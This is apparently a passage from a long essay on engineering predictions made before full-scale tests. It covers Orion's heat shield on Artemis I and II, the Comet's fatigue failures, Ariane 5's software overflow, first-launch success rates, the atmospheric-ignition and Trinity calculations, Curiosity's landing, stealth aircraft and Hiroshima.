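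The cracking occurs in a single block of Avcoat, so testing one block could have supplied much of the missing information, as testing lithium-7 could have before Castle Bravo.

### The decision to fly Artemis II with the same shield

By the time NASA understood the damage, it had already installed a nearly identical shield on the capsule for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts around the Moon. NASA chose to keep it and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere rather than replace the shield with one made of more permeable Avcoat. An independent review team led by Paul Hill, a former Shuttle flight director, agreed with NASA's explanation of the damage.

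The new path came down more steeply and greatly reduced the skip. According to Marín, the aim was to shorten the shield's exposure to high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13. The capsule had just as much energy to lose as before, so it had to lose it faster. If NASA's explanation was right, stronger heating over a shorter time would let the char form properly and leave less time for gas to collect. The change also brought the flight closer to the conditions in which the original ground tests had gone well, so the engineers could rely on what they knew about the material instead of extending the model to cover the original flight.

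This reduced the distance Orion could travel after entering the atmosphere from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, according to *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026), an Ars Technica article. A shorter range leaves fewer alternatives if the weather is bad at the planned landing site.

Some former astronauts objected to flying the shield. Charles Camarda, who had worked as a research scientist at NASA for two decades, spent months trying to persuade the agency's leaders to heed his warnings. He thought NASA could have solved the problem much earlier but had kept postponing it, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Even people who thought the mission safe acknowledged some unknown risk. The former astronaut Danny Olivas called the shield "a deviant heat shield" in another CNN report, carried by AccuWeather.

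NASA's leaders expressed no such doubt in public. In January 2026, Scientific American quoted NASA administrator Jared Isaacman as saying he had "full confidence" in the capsule and its shield. Two concerned former astronauts met Hill's team and NASA's engineers that month, and afterwards appeared to accept the decision, according to The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* Francesco Panerai, an aerospace engineer at the University of Illinois who once worked on heat protection at NASA, also concluded that the shield could fly with acceptable risk.

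NASA and its critics disagreed partly about how much risk was acceptable, which evidence about the cause of the damage could not settle. NASA had a tested explanation for the cracking and evidence that the new path would reduce it. The critics could reply that NASA had also trusted its tests before Artemis I, and that it should not have a crew aboard when it first tested the new explanation at full scale.

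### What the inspection found

Artemis II returned on 10 April 2026 at about 11 kilometres per second, and its crew landed safely in the Pacific. In its first assessment that month, NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield had lost much less char than on Artemis I, in fewer and smaller places. This was consistent with the ground tests it had run since Artemis I. After a longer analysis, NASA (2026) confirmed in October that the shield had performed as expected.

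EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that NASA counted 9 places where char had come off on Artemis II, compared with 103 on Artemis I. NASA put both the cracking and the loss of material at about a tenth of the earlier level and attributed the improvement to the shorter flight path. Technicians began taking samples and X-ray scans of the shield in August and were still doing some of that work in October.

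The safe landing alone is weak evidence about whether the critics were too cautious. A shield with a one in ten chance of failing would still have worked nine times out of ten. The drop from 103 damaged places to 9 is more informative because it tests NASA's explanation. The shield was nearly the same and the speed was similar. The main deliberate change was the path, and the damage fell sharply, as NASA's account implied it would. That prediction was correct, though less precise than a forecast of the number of holes would have been.

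NASA also could not have made that prediction in 2022, before it had measured the damage to a whole shield, read the sensors inside it, and reproduced the cracking in the laboratory. For Artemis III and later missions, it is changing the material as well, to a more permeable Avcoat that should allow Orion to fly longer paths again. Hill expects that shield to come back without losing any char. NASA plans to fly Artemis III in 2027.

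## Flaws in the built object: the Comet, Ariane 5 and first rocket launches

Orion's heat shield cracked because of a process that its engineers had not tested under the right conditions. The designers of the Comet airliner and the Ariane 5 rocket worked with much better-understood physics. The Comet failed at small areas of metal beside openings in its cabin, and Ariane 5 failed because of a single conversion between number formats in its software.

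### The Comet's cabin

In May 1952 the Comet, made by the British company de Havilland, became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. To keep passengers comfortable, de Havilland pressurized the cabin to up to 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi) above the outside air, a difference about 50 percent larger than usual.

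On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline suspended its Comet services. A committee considered fire the most likely cause, but had the aircraft modified to deal with every cause it could think of. Services resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet fell into the sea near Naples, killing 21 people.

The cause was metal fatigue, in which metal can break under a repeated load much smaller than the steady load it could hold. Each flight put the Comet's cabin through one cycle of loading and unloading as it was pressurised and depressurised. The closer the stress comes to the metal's breaking strength, the fewer cycles the metal survives. The court of inquiry's report, *Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955), explains that only experiments can show how many cycles a material will survive at a given stress.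 Even then, supposedly identical structures under high stress differ in life by a factor of at least nine.

British rules required a cabin design that could hold twice the working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin to hold two and a half times the working pressure, and tested sections of it at twice the working pressure. The company and the regulators believed that a cabin that survived this test would never fail from fatigue at normal pressure.

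The designers calculated an average stress of 28,000 psi over the two or three inches of skin near the window corners, less than half the alloy's breaking strength of about 65,000. The stress at the edge of the window was higher, because skin cannot carry load across a hole, so the load goes around it and concentrates at the corners. After the accidents, the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government's research centre at Farnborough, measured the strain near a window and estimated a stress of 43,000 psi at the edge. Other loads in flight brought the total to 45,700, or 70 percent of the breaking strength.

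The court called a direct comparison of 28,000 with 45,700 misleading, because the first figure is an average and the second is a peak. De Havilland's average may have been about right. The company had not tried to calculate the peak, because it trusted no method of doing so and preferred to rely on tests.

### A fuselage in a water tank

The RAE tested how long a cabin would last by building a tank around the fuselage of another Comet, filling both with water, and pumping more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a burst would do little damage. With air, the cabin would have exploded with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Jacks flexed the wings to imitate gusts. According to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, five minutes in the tank wore the aircraft as much as a three-hour flight.

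The cabin failed at a window corner after 1,830 simulated flights. The aircraft had already made 1,230 real flights, for a total of 3,060. De Havilland had expected about 10,000. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900.

Walter Tye, the chief technical officer of the board that certified British airliners, thought it improbable that two aircraft would both fail at about a third of the life found in the tank. The RAE replied that 900 and 3,060 differ by a factor of only 3.4, well within the usual scatter. Wreckage from Elba supported the RAE. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue at a bolt hole, beside a window that covered a radio aerial. Investigators recovered very little of the Naples aircraft, so they could only infer that fatigue caused that accident.

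### Why the 1953 pressure test misled

De Havilland had already run a similar test in 1953. It pressurised the front section of a cabin repeatedly, and the skin cracked at a window corner only after about 18,000 cycles, nearly twice the planned life of the aircraft and six times what the RAE later found. Because of this result, the designers did not suspect the cabin after the Elba accident.

De Havilland had used the same section for its earlier strength tests, including two at double the working pressure. It cited these tests as a reason to doubt the RAE's estimate, because a corner stress of 43,000 psi at working pressure should have reached 86,000 psi at double pressure, far more than the metal could bear. But the metal at the corner can stretch slightly instead of breaking, and the surrounding skin then takes more of the load.

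That stretch also protects the corner afterwards. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the metal stretches permanently at 60,000 psi. At twice the working pressure, the corner reaches 60,000 and stretches. When the pressure comes off, the stress falls by the full 86,000, to minus 26,000, because the surrounding skin is squeezing the stretched spot. When the cabin next reaches working pressure, the stress rises by 43,000 to only 17,000. The strength test had therefore made the section more resistant to fatigue at its weakest point. The Comet in the RAE's tank had never been pressurized above one and a third times the working pressure.

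The court considered this at least part of the explanation. De Havilland had also closed the open end of the section with a stiff wall near the windows, which would have changed the stresses around them. And it had tested only one section, which might have been unusually durable.

Routine checks on the aircraft were no better at predicting failure. Both lost Comets had passed a pressure test at 11 psi about two months before they broke up. Such a test shows that a cabin can hold the pressure that day, but not how many more flights it will survive.

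More thought could have exposed the weakness in the 1953 test. Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the court he had known that the earlier loading might lengthen the section's life, but had thought 18,000 cycles left such a large margin that it did not matter. The court found this reasonable given what people knew then, but the margin came from the same test, so he had reason to doubt it.

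After the tank failure, the RAE's director, Arnold Hall, used existing theory to estimate the stress around an opening of that shape in a pressurised cylinder. His result was rough but supported the measured figure, and the court concluded that designers could make more use of such methods. A designer with a modern computer and the data of 1950 could therefore have found the high stress before the Comet flew. Predicting how many flights the cabin would last would also have required fatigue data on the alloy, which engineers can get by testing small samples. Even with good data, the scatter in fatigue life would have left a wide range of possible answers. But a designer who knew of the high stress could have thickened the skin and strengthened the windows, as de Havilland did for later Comets, without knowing the exact life.

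### Ariane 5 and the number that was too large

Ariane 5, a European rocket, first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the launch sequence began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which senses the rocket's motion and orientation. The system's design, including its software, was almost the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

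The software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On this flight the value was larger, so the conversion failed. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error.

Ariane 5 carried two of these units in case one broke, but both ran the same software, and the backup had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer processed as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

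The programmers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large margin. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. If a value proportional to that velocity reached a third of its limit on Ariane 4, it would exceed the limit by two-thirds on Ariane 5.

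Ariane 5 did not need this calculation after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it continued into the flight so that controllers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. The engineers left the feature in Ariane 5 to keep the two versions alike.

### The simulation that nobody ran

The partners in the project had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit against it. Engineers simulated complete flights many times, but with a program that imitated the unit's output. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered the units already qualified and partly because the test signals would not have been precise enough. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that a unit that had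 worked on Ariane 4 would work on a different rocket.

After the accident, investigators ran the unit's real software with the trajectory from the flight, and it failed in the same way. The board wrote that a ground test before launch, using signals based on the predicted flight, would have exposed the problem.

Simulation is unusually reliable for this kind of error because engineers can run the same guidance program on the ground that will run in flight, whereas a computer model of a Comet window only approximates the metal. Engineers still have to predict the signals the program will receive, but for Ariane 5 they had predicted the trajectory well enough to do this.

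More reasoning alone would therefore have saved the flight. The program, the limit of 32,767 and the planned trajectory were all available, so nobody needed a new measurement. The hard part was noticing which of many old assumptions no longer held, especially since the justification for leaving the variables unprotected was hard to find in the project's documents. The board recommended listing every such assumption and checking the range of every variable. This is tedious for people, but an AI with access to the code and documents could do it thoroughly.

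The flight also revealed a problem unrelated to the software. From 22 seconds after ignition, the hydraulic pressure in the system that steers the main engine began to vary about ten times a second, and engineers had not fully explained this when the board reported. Correcting the software would have prevented the failure that destroyed the rocket, but the first flight would still have shown engineers something they had not predicted.

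### How often first launches succeed

First launches of new rockets fail much more often than later ones. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, based on a commercial launch database, counts 22 successes in 40 first flights from 2010 to March 2025. Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* reports eight failures in 259 orbital launches of all kinds in 2024, and Wikipedia's *2026 in spaceflight* lists 98 successes in 104 launches up to early May 2026.

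The count depends on what qualifies as a success. Slingshot treats the first flight of Ariane 6, in July 2024, as a failure, although the rocket reached orbit and released satellites before its upper stage failed to complete its last manoeuvre. It counts New Glenn's first flight, in January 2025, as a success because the rocket reached orbit, although Blue Origin lost the booster it had hoped to land. The German company Isar Aerospace launched its first Spectrum rocket in March 2025, and it fell into the sea after about 30 seconds. Isar's chief executive called the flight "a great success", but Slingshot recorded it as a failure.

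Later first launches have also had mixed results. The Australian rocket Eris flew for only about 14 seconds in July 2025. China's Zhuque-3 reached orbit that December but lost its booster during the landing attempt.

A builder's experience makes a large difference. The *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, compares the first two flights of new rockets from builders with and without a previous successful launch. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) gives a broader count, which covers experienced American builders and includes significantly modified versions of existing rockets. The table also includes an older tally from The Space Review and one from Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013).

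| Source | Flights counted | Period | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Review | First flight of each rocket family | Up to 2006 | 25 of 48 (52%) |
| Seradata | First flights of brand-new rockets | 2000–2013 | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Slingshot | First flights of new rockets | 2010–March 2025 | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| FAA | First two flights, new builders | 1980–2002 | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| FAA | First two flights, experienced builders | 1980–2002 | 13 of 18 (72%) |
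| Cross and Vesely | First two flights of new or modified rockets, experienced US builders | 1980–2017 | 136 of 151 (90%) |

In 2013 Seradata thought first flights were becoming more reliable, because brand-new rockets had failed on half of their first flights since 1990 but on only three in ten since 2000. The later figures do not show a lasting improvement. The overall success rate for first flights stayed near one half, even though computers became much more powerful between the first rockets and the latest.

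Better simulation may still have helped, because the builders changed too. Many recent rockets came from young companies with small budgets. In Slingshot's list, all five new models of China's state-built Long March rockets succeeded on their first launch. The first orbital rockets of Rocket Lab, Virgin Orbit, Firefly, ABL, Relativity, Space One and Isar all failed on theirs. New companies can succeed, as Blue Origin did with New Glenn, but experienced builders did better in the FAA's data too. If experience made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40.

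### Why builders with good simulations expect early failures

Cross and Vesely, who both worked at NASA, explain that engineers' risk calculations usually describe a mature rocket, after tests and flights have removed many of its flaws. For a typical new rocket, the risk on the first flight can be about ten times higher. The calculations tend to leave out or underestimate design errors, poor quality control, faulty installation, and problems that appear only when all the parts work together.

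They estimated the risk for an imaginary rocket from how each kind of part had performed on early flights. Fairings, the covers that protect a satellite during the climb, had failed to separate properly on three of 149 flights, or about 2 percent. First-stage engines had failed about 1 percent of the time, and the imaginary rocket had three of them. Combining the figures for all its parts gave a 13.4 percent chance of failure on the first flight, or about 1 in 7. After ten flights without a failure, the estimate fell to 1 in 75. Of the 15 early failures in their data, six occurred when a stage or fairing had to separate. Separation is brief and easy to describe, but it depends on many parts working together.

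Cross and Vesely lower the estimate of first-flight risk when a rocket reuses parts that have already flown on other rockets. In their example, reused boosters and upper-stage engines reduce the risk from 13.4 percent to about 9 percent. This is sensible on average, but Ariane 5's guidance unit had also flown successfully on another rocket before failing on Ariane 5. Cross and Vesely make no such reduction for the electronics in their hypothetical rocket, because the software would be new.

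The regulator, the FAA, also relies on flight records rather than a builder's simulations. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, it starts from the record of similar rockets by similar builders and uses a cautious estimate of the failure rate. Its 2025 draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, still bases estimates on flight history.

Builders normally test engines and other parts before the first launch, as Rocketdyne did with the F-1, so a designer who could test nothing would probably succeed less often. Still, a success rate near one half means that calculation and component tests are often enough to make a very complicated machine work the first time.

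Flying a rocket also finds faults quickly. In Slingshot's data, the failure rate falls from 45 percent on the first flight to 27 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. Part of this drop is a selection effect, because some builders gave up after one failure. Still, Electron, LauncherOne and Japan's H3 all failed on their first flight and succeeded on the next four. A company that expects to learn this way can leave customers' satellites off the first launch and carry instruments instead. Spectrum's upper stage carried sensors to measure the vibration and acceleration that a satellite would experience, but the flight lasted only about 30 seconds.

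## Cases where calculation held without a full-scale test

About half of all new rockets reach orbit on their first launch. Those successes deserve as much scrutiny as the failures, since a prediction may come true because the engineers had already measured nearly everything that mattered, or because a mistake happened to do no harm. Before the first nuclear test, physicists had to rely on calculation to judge whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because a wrong answer might have killed everyone on Earth.

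### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller asked whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to become director of Los Alamos, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm that this would not happen. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, calculated that ignition was "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

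A fire spreads only if the burning part produces heat faster than it loses it, and the same is true of a patch of very hot air. Let G be the energy that fusion produces in the patch each second, and L the energy that escapes from it each second. Then

safety factor = L ÷ G

If the safety factor is above 1, the patch cools, fusion slows down and the burning dies out.

Positively charged nitrogen nuclei repel each other, so they rarely fuse unless they collide at very high speed. G is therefore tiny in moderately hot air and rises steeply with temperature. The losses come mainly from electrons, which emit X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes. Stars can keep burning because their interiors trap radiation, and in the Sun, energy takes millions of years to get out.

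In 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full comparison in a classified report and found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety factor shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 near 100 billion degrees, where overestimating the losses by 60 percent would have eliminated the margin. But an atomic bomb heats the air around it to only about a million degrees, where the margin was vastly larger. To keep a reaction going at 100 billion degrees, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres across, and the nuclei alone would have absorbed nearly a million times the energy of the first atomic explosion. The factor of 1.6 also left out a process by which electrons pass energy to light, which the report describes as a further safety factor, as quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

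### Why a bound was easier than a forecast

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed the worst case. If every close collision led to fusion, the energy produced would be M. The energy actually produced, G, is M multiplied by the fraction of close collisions that lead to fusion. That fraction can't be more than 1, so if the energy lost, L, is larger than M, it is also larger than G. The physicists also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that any likely reaction could supply. They would have needed to know the actual fraction to forecast how much nitrogen would fuse.

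In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares the atmospheric nitrogen calculation with the one for Castle Bravo, and is glad that physicists got the lithium wrong and the nitrogen right. The difference was not simply luck, because the two groups treated an unknown reaction rate in opposite ways. Bravo's designers in effect set it to zero, while the nitrogen calculation used the highest possible value. The upper bound on Bravo's yield, which also allowed for more than the designers expected, held too.

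A bound still fails if the calculation leaves out a process. The 1946 report conceded that air might burn in some more complicated way, and called for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Bethe (1946) gave a partly independent argument in a public article that March, when people worried that the coming Navy tests might ignite the sea. The centres of stars are at about 20 million degrees, much hotter than the air or water around a bomb, and stars contain plenty of every element that is common in air and water. If those elements reacted easily, stars would have used them up. The reaction between hydrogen and carbon, one of the main reactions in stars, would take several million years to consume the Sun's carbon, which is at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion. In water at stellar temperatures, the most likely reactions would release about 10²⁶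 times less energy than would be lost.

Bethe admitted that the temperatures inside stars were partly theoretical, so he treated the stars only as supporting evidence. He answered the objection that he was extrapolating by pointing out that the collisions had less energy than the ones physicists normally studied, and that the theory had always worked when they extended it to lower energies. The main danger was a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually often. Bethe wrote that even the strongest possible resonance left the result many powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

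### What later measurements showed

In the early 1950s, years after the first atomic bomb, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's group had assumed, so the assumption had erred on the safe side, as the group had intended. Weaver and Wood (1979), in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a propagating nuclear explosion under any circumstances. They calculated that the oceans would need about 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as they have, and a 20-million-megaton explosion to start the reaction.

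The best-known probability for the disaster, "slightly less" than one in three million, comes from the writer Pearl Buck, who reported it in 1959 after interviewing Compton. Bethe replied that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance at all. He told Horgan that ignition never crossed his mind at the test. By then the remaining doubt was mostly about whether the argument contained a mistake, which calculating G and L cannot settle.

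The atmosphere's survival is poor evidence that the physicists were careful, because nobody would be around to discuss the case if they had been wrong. The size of the margin is better evidence, since an error of a factor of a thousand in the fusion rate would not have mattered at the temperatures a bomb produces. But the decision to go ahead looks less careful than the physics. Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted experiments in 1942, and the test took place in 1945 with no data on the relevant reactions. In October 1945, Teller wrote that the risk had been greater for the first bomb than it would be for a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

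### The Trinity forecasts

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity. The scientists had to predict whether the bomb would work and how large the explosion would be.

Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory, puts the official most probable yield at 4 kilotons as late as 10 July. James Conant, a senior science adviser to the project, recorded in his *Notes on the “Trinity” Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range* (1945) that entries in the scientists' betting pool ranged from zero to 18 kilotons, with perhaps one at 50. The table compares the forecasts with the best modern estimate of the yield, 24.8 kilotons.

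| Forecast | Kilotons | Modern yield ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer, by reputation | 0.2 | 124 |
| George Kistiakowsky, head of explosives | about 1 | 25 |
| Official most probable yield | 4 | 6.2 |
| Conant (never entered) | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Bethe | 8 | 3.1 |
| Isidor Rabi, the winner | 18 | 1.38 |
| Upper limit for safety planning | 20 | 1.24 |
| Teller | 45 | 0.55 |

The official forecast missed by a larger factor than the one for Castle Bravo. Nobody remembers it as a failure, because the bomb worked.

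The pool is weak evidence about the calculations, since people chose their numbers for various reasons. Rabi arrived late and took 18 only because the lower numbers were taken. Kistiakowsky, a chemist, said in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* that he had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' yield calculations. Bethe later explained that he had preferred the 8 kilotons calculated by the physicist Emilio Segrè to the 20 kilotons calculated by a junior member of Segrè's group. So someone had a nearly correct number before the test, but the senior people had no good way to tell it was the better one.

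Trinity's yield was hard to measure. Chemists compared the leftover fuel with the products of the reaction in debris from the site, but their samples disagreed by about 20 percent, and the products they needed decayed within months. Their first figure was about 18 kilotons, and the official one later rose to 21. In *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021) analyzed 13 pieces of trinitite, the glass that the explosion made from desert sand. They used modern instruments to count the stable atoms left after the reaction products decayed. Together with other measurements and simulations, these counts gave a yield of 24.8 kilotons, plus or minus 2.

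That figure puts the explosion about a quarter above the 20 kilotons the safety plans had allowed for. The original estimate was within that limit, so for many years the limit would have looked adequate.

The prediction that the bomb would work was correct, although few people at the site had been sure of it. Oppenheimer bet Kistiakowsky ten dollars that it wouldn't. Shortly before the test, measurements from a trial without nuclear material suggested that the bomb would fail. Bethe spent the night checking them and reported that they were also consistent with a perfect result. OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, quotes the physicist Norris Bradbury as saying afterwards that the bomb "did not fit into any preconceptions possessed by anybody".

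The scientists behind Trinity had probably understood what was needed, since a second bomb of the same type worked over Nagasaki 24 days later, and two successes are less likely to be luck than one. They had also done a great deal of measuring. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that the American programme employed a thousandth of the country's population at its peak. Trinity shows how well people could predict a first explosion after an enormous experimental effort, and even then they were unsure of the yield by a factor of 100 or more.

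### A hydrogen bomb that nobody built

The physicists at Berkeley in 1942 also discussed a far more powerful fusion weapon. According to Bethe, they thought the fuel might be very easy to ignite. It remained the favoured idea for the rest of the decade, and in January 1950 President Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

That year, a long hand calculation by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleague Cornelius Everett indicated that the design would probably fail. Further work by Ulam and Enrico Fermi supported this conclusion, as did a calculation on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Los Alamos never built the device. In early 1951 Teller and Ulam proposed a different approach, which won over several advisers who had opposed the programme, and the laboratory tested it in November 1952 as Ivy Mike.

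The calculation saved the laboratory an expensive failure and redirected the whole programme. The case also shows earlier calculation going wrong, because simpler estimates had kept the idea under consideration for eight years. Nobody has ever checked the prediction by experiment. Successes of this kind are easy to overcount, because if the calculators had wrongly rejected a design that would have worked, the laboratory would still have dropped it and the error might never have been discovered.

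### Curiosity's landing on Mars

NASA's rover Curiosity landed on Mars in August 2012. It weighed about 900 kilograms, too much for the airbags that had cushioned earlier rovers, so engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory designed a new landing sequence. A capsule would enter the atmosphere at nearly 6 kilometres per second, slow behind a heat shield, and open a parachute while still supersonic. A rocket-powered platform would then drop out of the capsule, hover, and lower the rover to the ground on cables.

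Nobody could rehearse this on Earth, where gravity is more than two and a half times as strong as on Mars and the air near the ground is roughly a hundred times as dense. The engineers tested the parts beforehand, but the first complete trial was the mission itself, as with the Shuttle's crewed first flight.

| Part | Test on Earth | What the test lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Heat shield | Samples in jets of very hot gas | A whole shield at flight speed |
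| Parachute | Full size in a slow wind tunnel, small models in a supersonic one | A full-size parachute opening at supersonic speed |
| Landing radar | Flights on a helicopter and a fighter jet | The real descent from start to finish |
| Engines | Firings on a test stand | Free flight in Martian gravity |
| Cables and wheels | Lowering and drop tests in a laboratory | A hovering platform overhead |

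NASA first chose a heat shield material for Curiosity that had flown on earlier Mars missions. Samples failed badly in tests under the harsher conditions expected for Curiosity, so NASA replaced a material it would have kept if it had relied on the flight record alone.

Engineers combined the parts in simulation, running thousands of imaginary landings with different winds, air densities and sensor errors. These gave a target zone about 20 kilometres long and 7 wide. Every stage worked, and Curiosity came down about 2.4 kilometres from the zone's centre. The heat shield seems to have worn away less than the models predicted, which was an error in the safe direction. But after landing, engineers found that one of the rover's wind sensors no longer worked properly, and they suspect that the engines had thrown pebbles at it.

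The parachute may have been the luckiest part of Curiosity's landing. In 2014 and 2015, NASA tested larger parachutes at supersonic speed high above the Earth, and they tore apart under smaller loads than they had survived in slower tests. This cast doubt on whether low-speed wind tunnel tests could predict how a parachute would hold up when it opened at supersonic speed, and NASA later tested the next rover's parachute in supersonic flight. Curiosity's parachute had enough margin, but the engineers had less reason to be sure of that than they thought.

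The next rover, Perseverance, landed in 2021 with nearly the same system, but two successes don't prove much. The European lander Schiaparelli had also gone through component tests and simulations before it crashed on Mars in 2016. It swung under its parachute faster than the simulations had predicted and overloaded a motion sensor. Its computer calculated that it was already on the ground when it was still several kilometres up.

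### Radar-evading aircraft

In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a theory of how waves scatter from objects with sharp edges. The US Air Force had it translated in 1971. A few years later Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed, realised that the theory could help predict how an aircraft would look on radar.

The easy part of predicting an aircraft's radar return is the reflection from its flat panels. A flat panel reflects most of the wave in one direction, as a mirror does with light, so a designer can tilt it to make the reflection miss the radar. But an edge scatters waves in many directions, including back to the radar. This hardly matters on an ordinary aircraft, because the direct reflections are so strong. Once the designer has removed them, much of the remaining return comes from the edges, and a calculation that handles edges poorly can be wrong by a large factor.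 Ufimtsev's theory provided the correction for edges.

Lockheed wrote a computer program to calculate radar reflections from shapes made of flat panels, and used it to choose an aircraft design faceted like a cut gemstone. The engineers then put models on a pole and pointed radar at them. The models reflected so little that the pole's own reflection interfered with the measurements, and the engineers had to build a pole that reflected less. The first prototype, called Have Blue, flew in December 1977.

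Scale models are much more trustworthy here than they were for the Shuttle. If an engineer makes a metal model a tenth of the aircraft's size and uses radar waves a tenth as long, the waves scatter in the same pattern as full-length waves do from the full-size aircraft.

The prediction also did not have to be precise, because the distance at which a radar can detect an object varies with the fourth root of the object's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar. An aircraft with a ten-thousandth of the usual cross-section can be detected at a tenth of the usual distance. If the predicted cross-section is half the true value, the true detection distance is only 19 percent greater than predicted. That made little practical difference, though a factor-of-two error would have been a serious miss in the Castle nuclear tests.

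The theory could not predict the condition of the finished aircraft. Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed division that built it, recalled a flight on which the prototype suddenly showed up clearly on radar because three screws were not quite tight. Both prototypes eventually crashed, for reasons unrelated to radar.

This case should most encourage a designer who can read published research but can't run experiments. The decisive idea was in print for more than a decade before anyone used it to shape an aircraft, much as the area rule went unnoticed in Hayes's thesis. But Lockheed probably would not have built an aircraft based on the program's output without the models.

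### Why these predictions held

The two predictions that relied most heavily on calculation were negative ones, that the air would not burn and that the favoured hydrogen bomb design would not work. By contrast, Trinity, Curiosity and Have Blue had to work, and their builders tested parts or models first.

To show that a process will fail, you only have to find one requirement it cannot meet, such as enough energy to make up for its losses. Showing that a device will work is harder, because every requirement must be met. If ten separate things have to go right and the designer is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all ten do is only about 60 percent. Testing the parts raises the designer's confidence in each of the ten, which is why the landing engineers spent so much effort on it.

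The nitrogen calculation also needed fewer measurements than a working device would, because a worst-case value could replace a missing one. Worst-case values work well for showing that nothing will happen. They are much less useful in designing a device, because one that has to work under the worst value of every unknown may be too heavy or expensive to build. Curiosity's engineers could add some margin to the parachute, but they could not have doubled the weight of everything.

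Luck is hardest to rule out when there was only one trial, and choosing famous successes adds to the problem. The engineers of failed missions such as Schiaparelli may have reasoned about as well as Curiosity's. This objection applies least to the nitrogen result, because later measurements tested its main assumption and showed it was pessimistic.

A prediction of failure applies only to the design examined. The 1950 calculations were probably right that the old hydrogen bomb design would fail, but they did not rule out other designs, and one worked within three years.

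## Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests: what the public record shows

On 6 August 1945, three weeks after the Trinity test, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. It was a different type from the Trinity bomb, and nobody had exploded one before. South Africa later built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them without a known full-scale test. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, yet officials still report every year on whether the arsenal would work.

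Taken alone, these cases suggest that a nuclear weapon does not need to be tested. How much they imply about reasoning without experiments depends on what else the builders had to work with.

### Hiroshima

Los Alamos skipped the test because its scientists trusted this design more than the one they tested at Trinity and had enough nuclear material for only one such bomb. On 23 July Oppenheimer forecast a yield of 12 to 20 kilotons and wrote that the chance of a poor result was small enough to ignore. Modern estimates put the yield at about 15 kilotons, or 0.94 times the midpoint of that range. The bomb had killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of the year.

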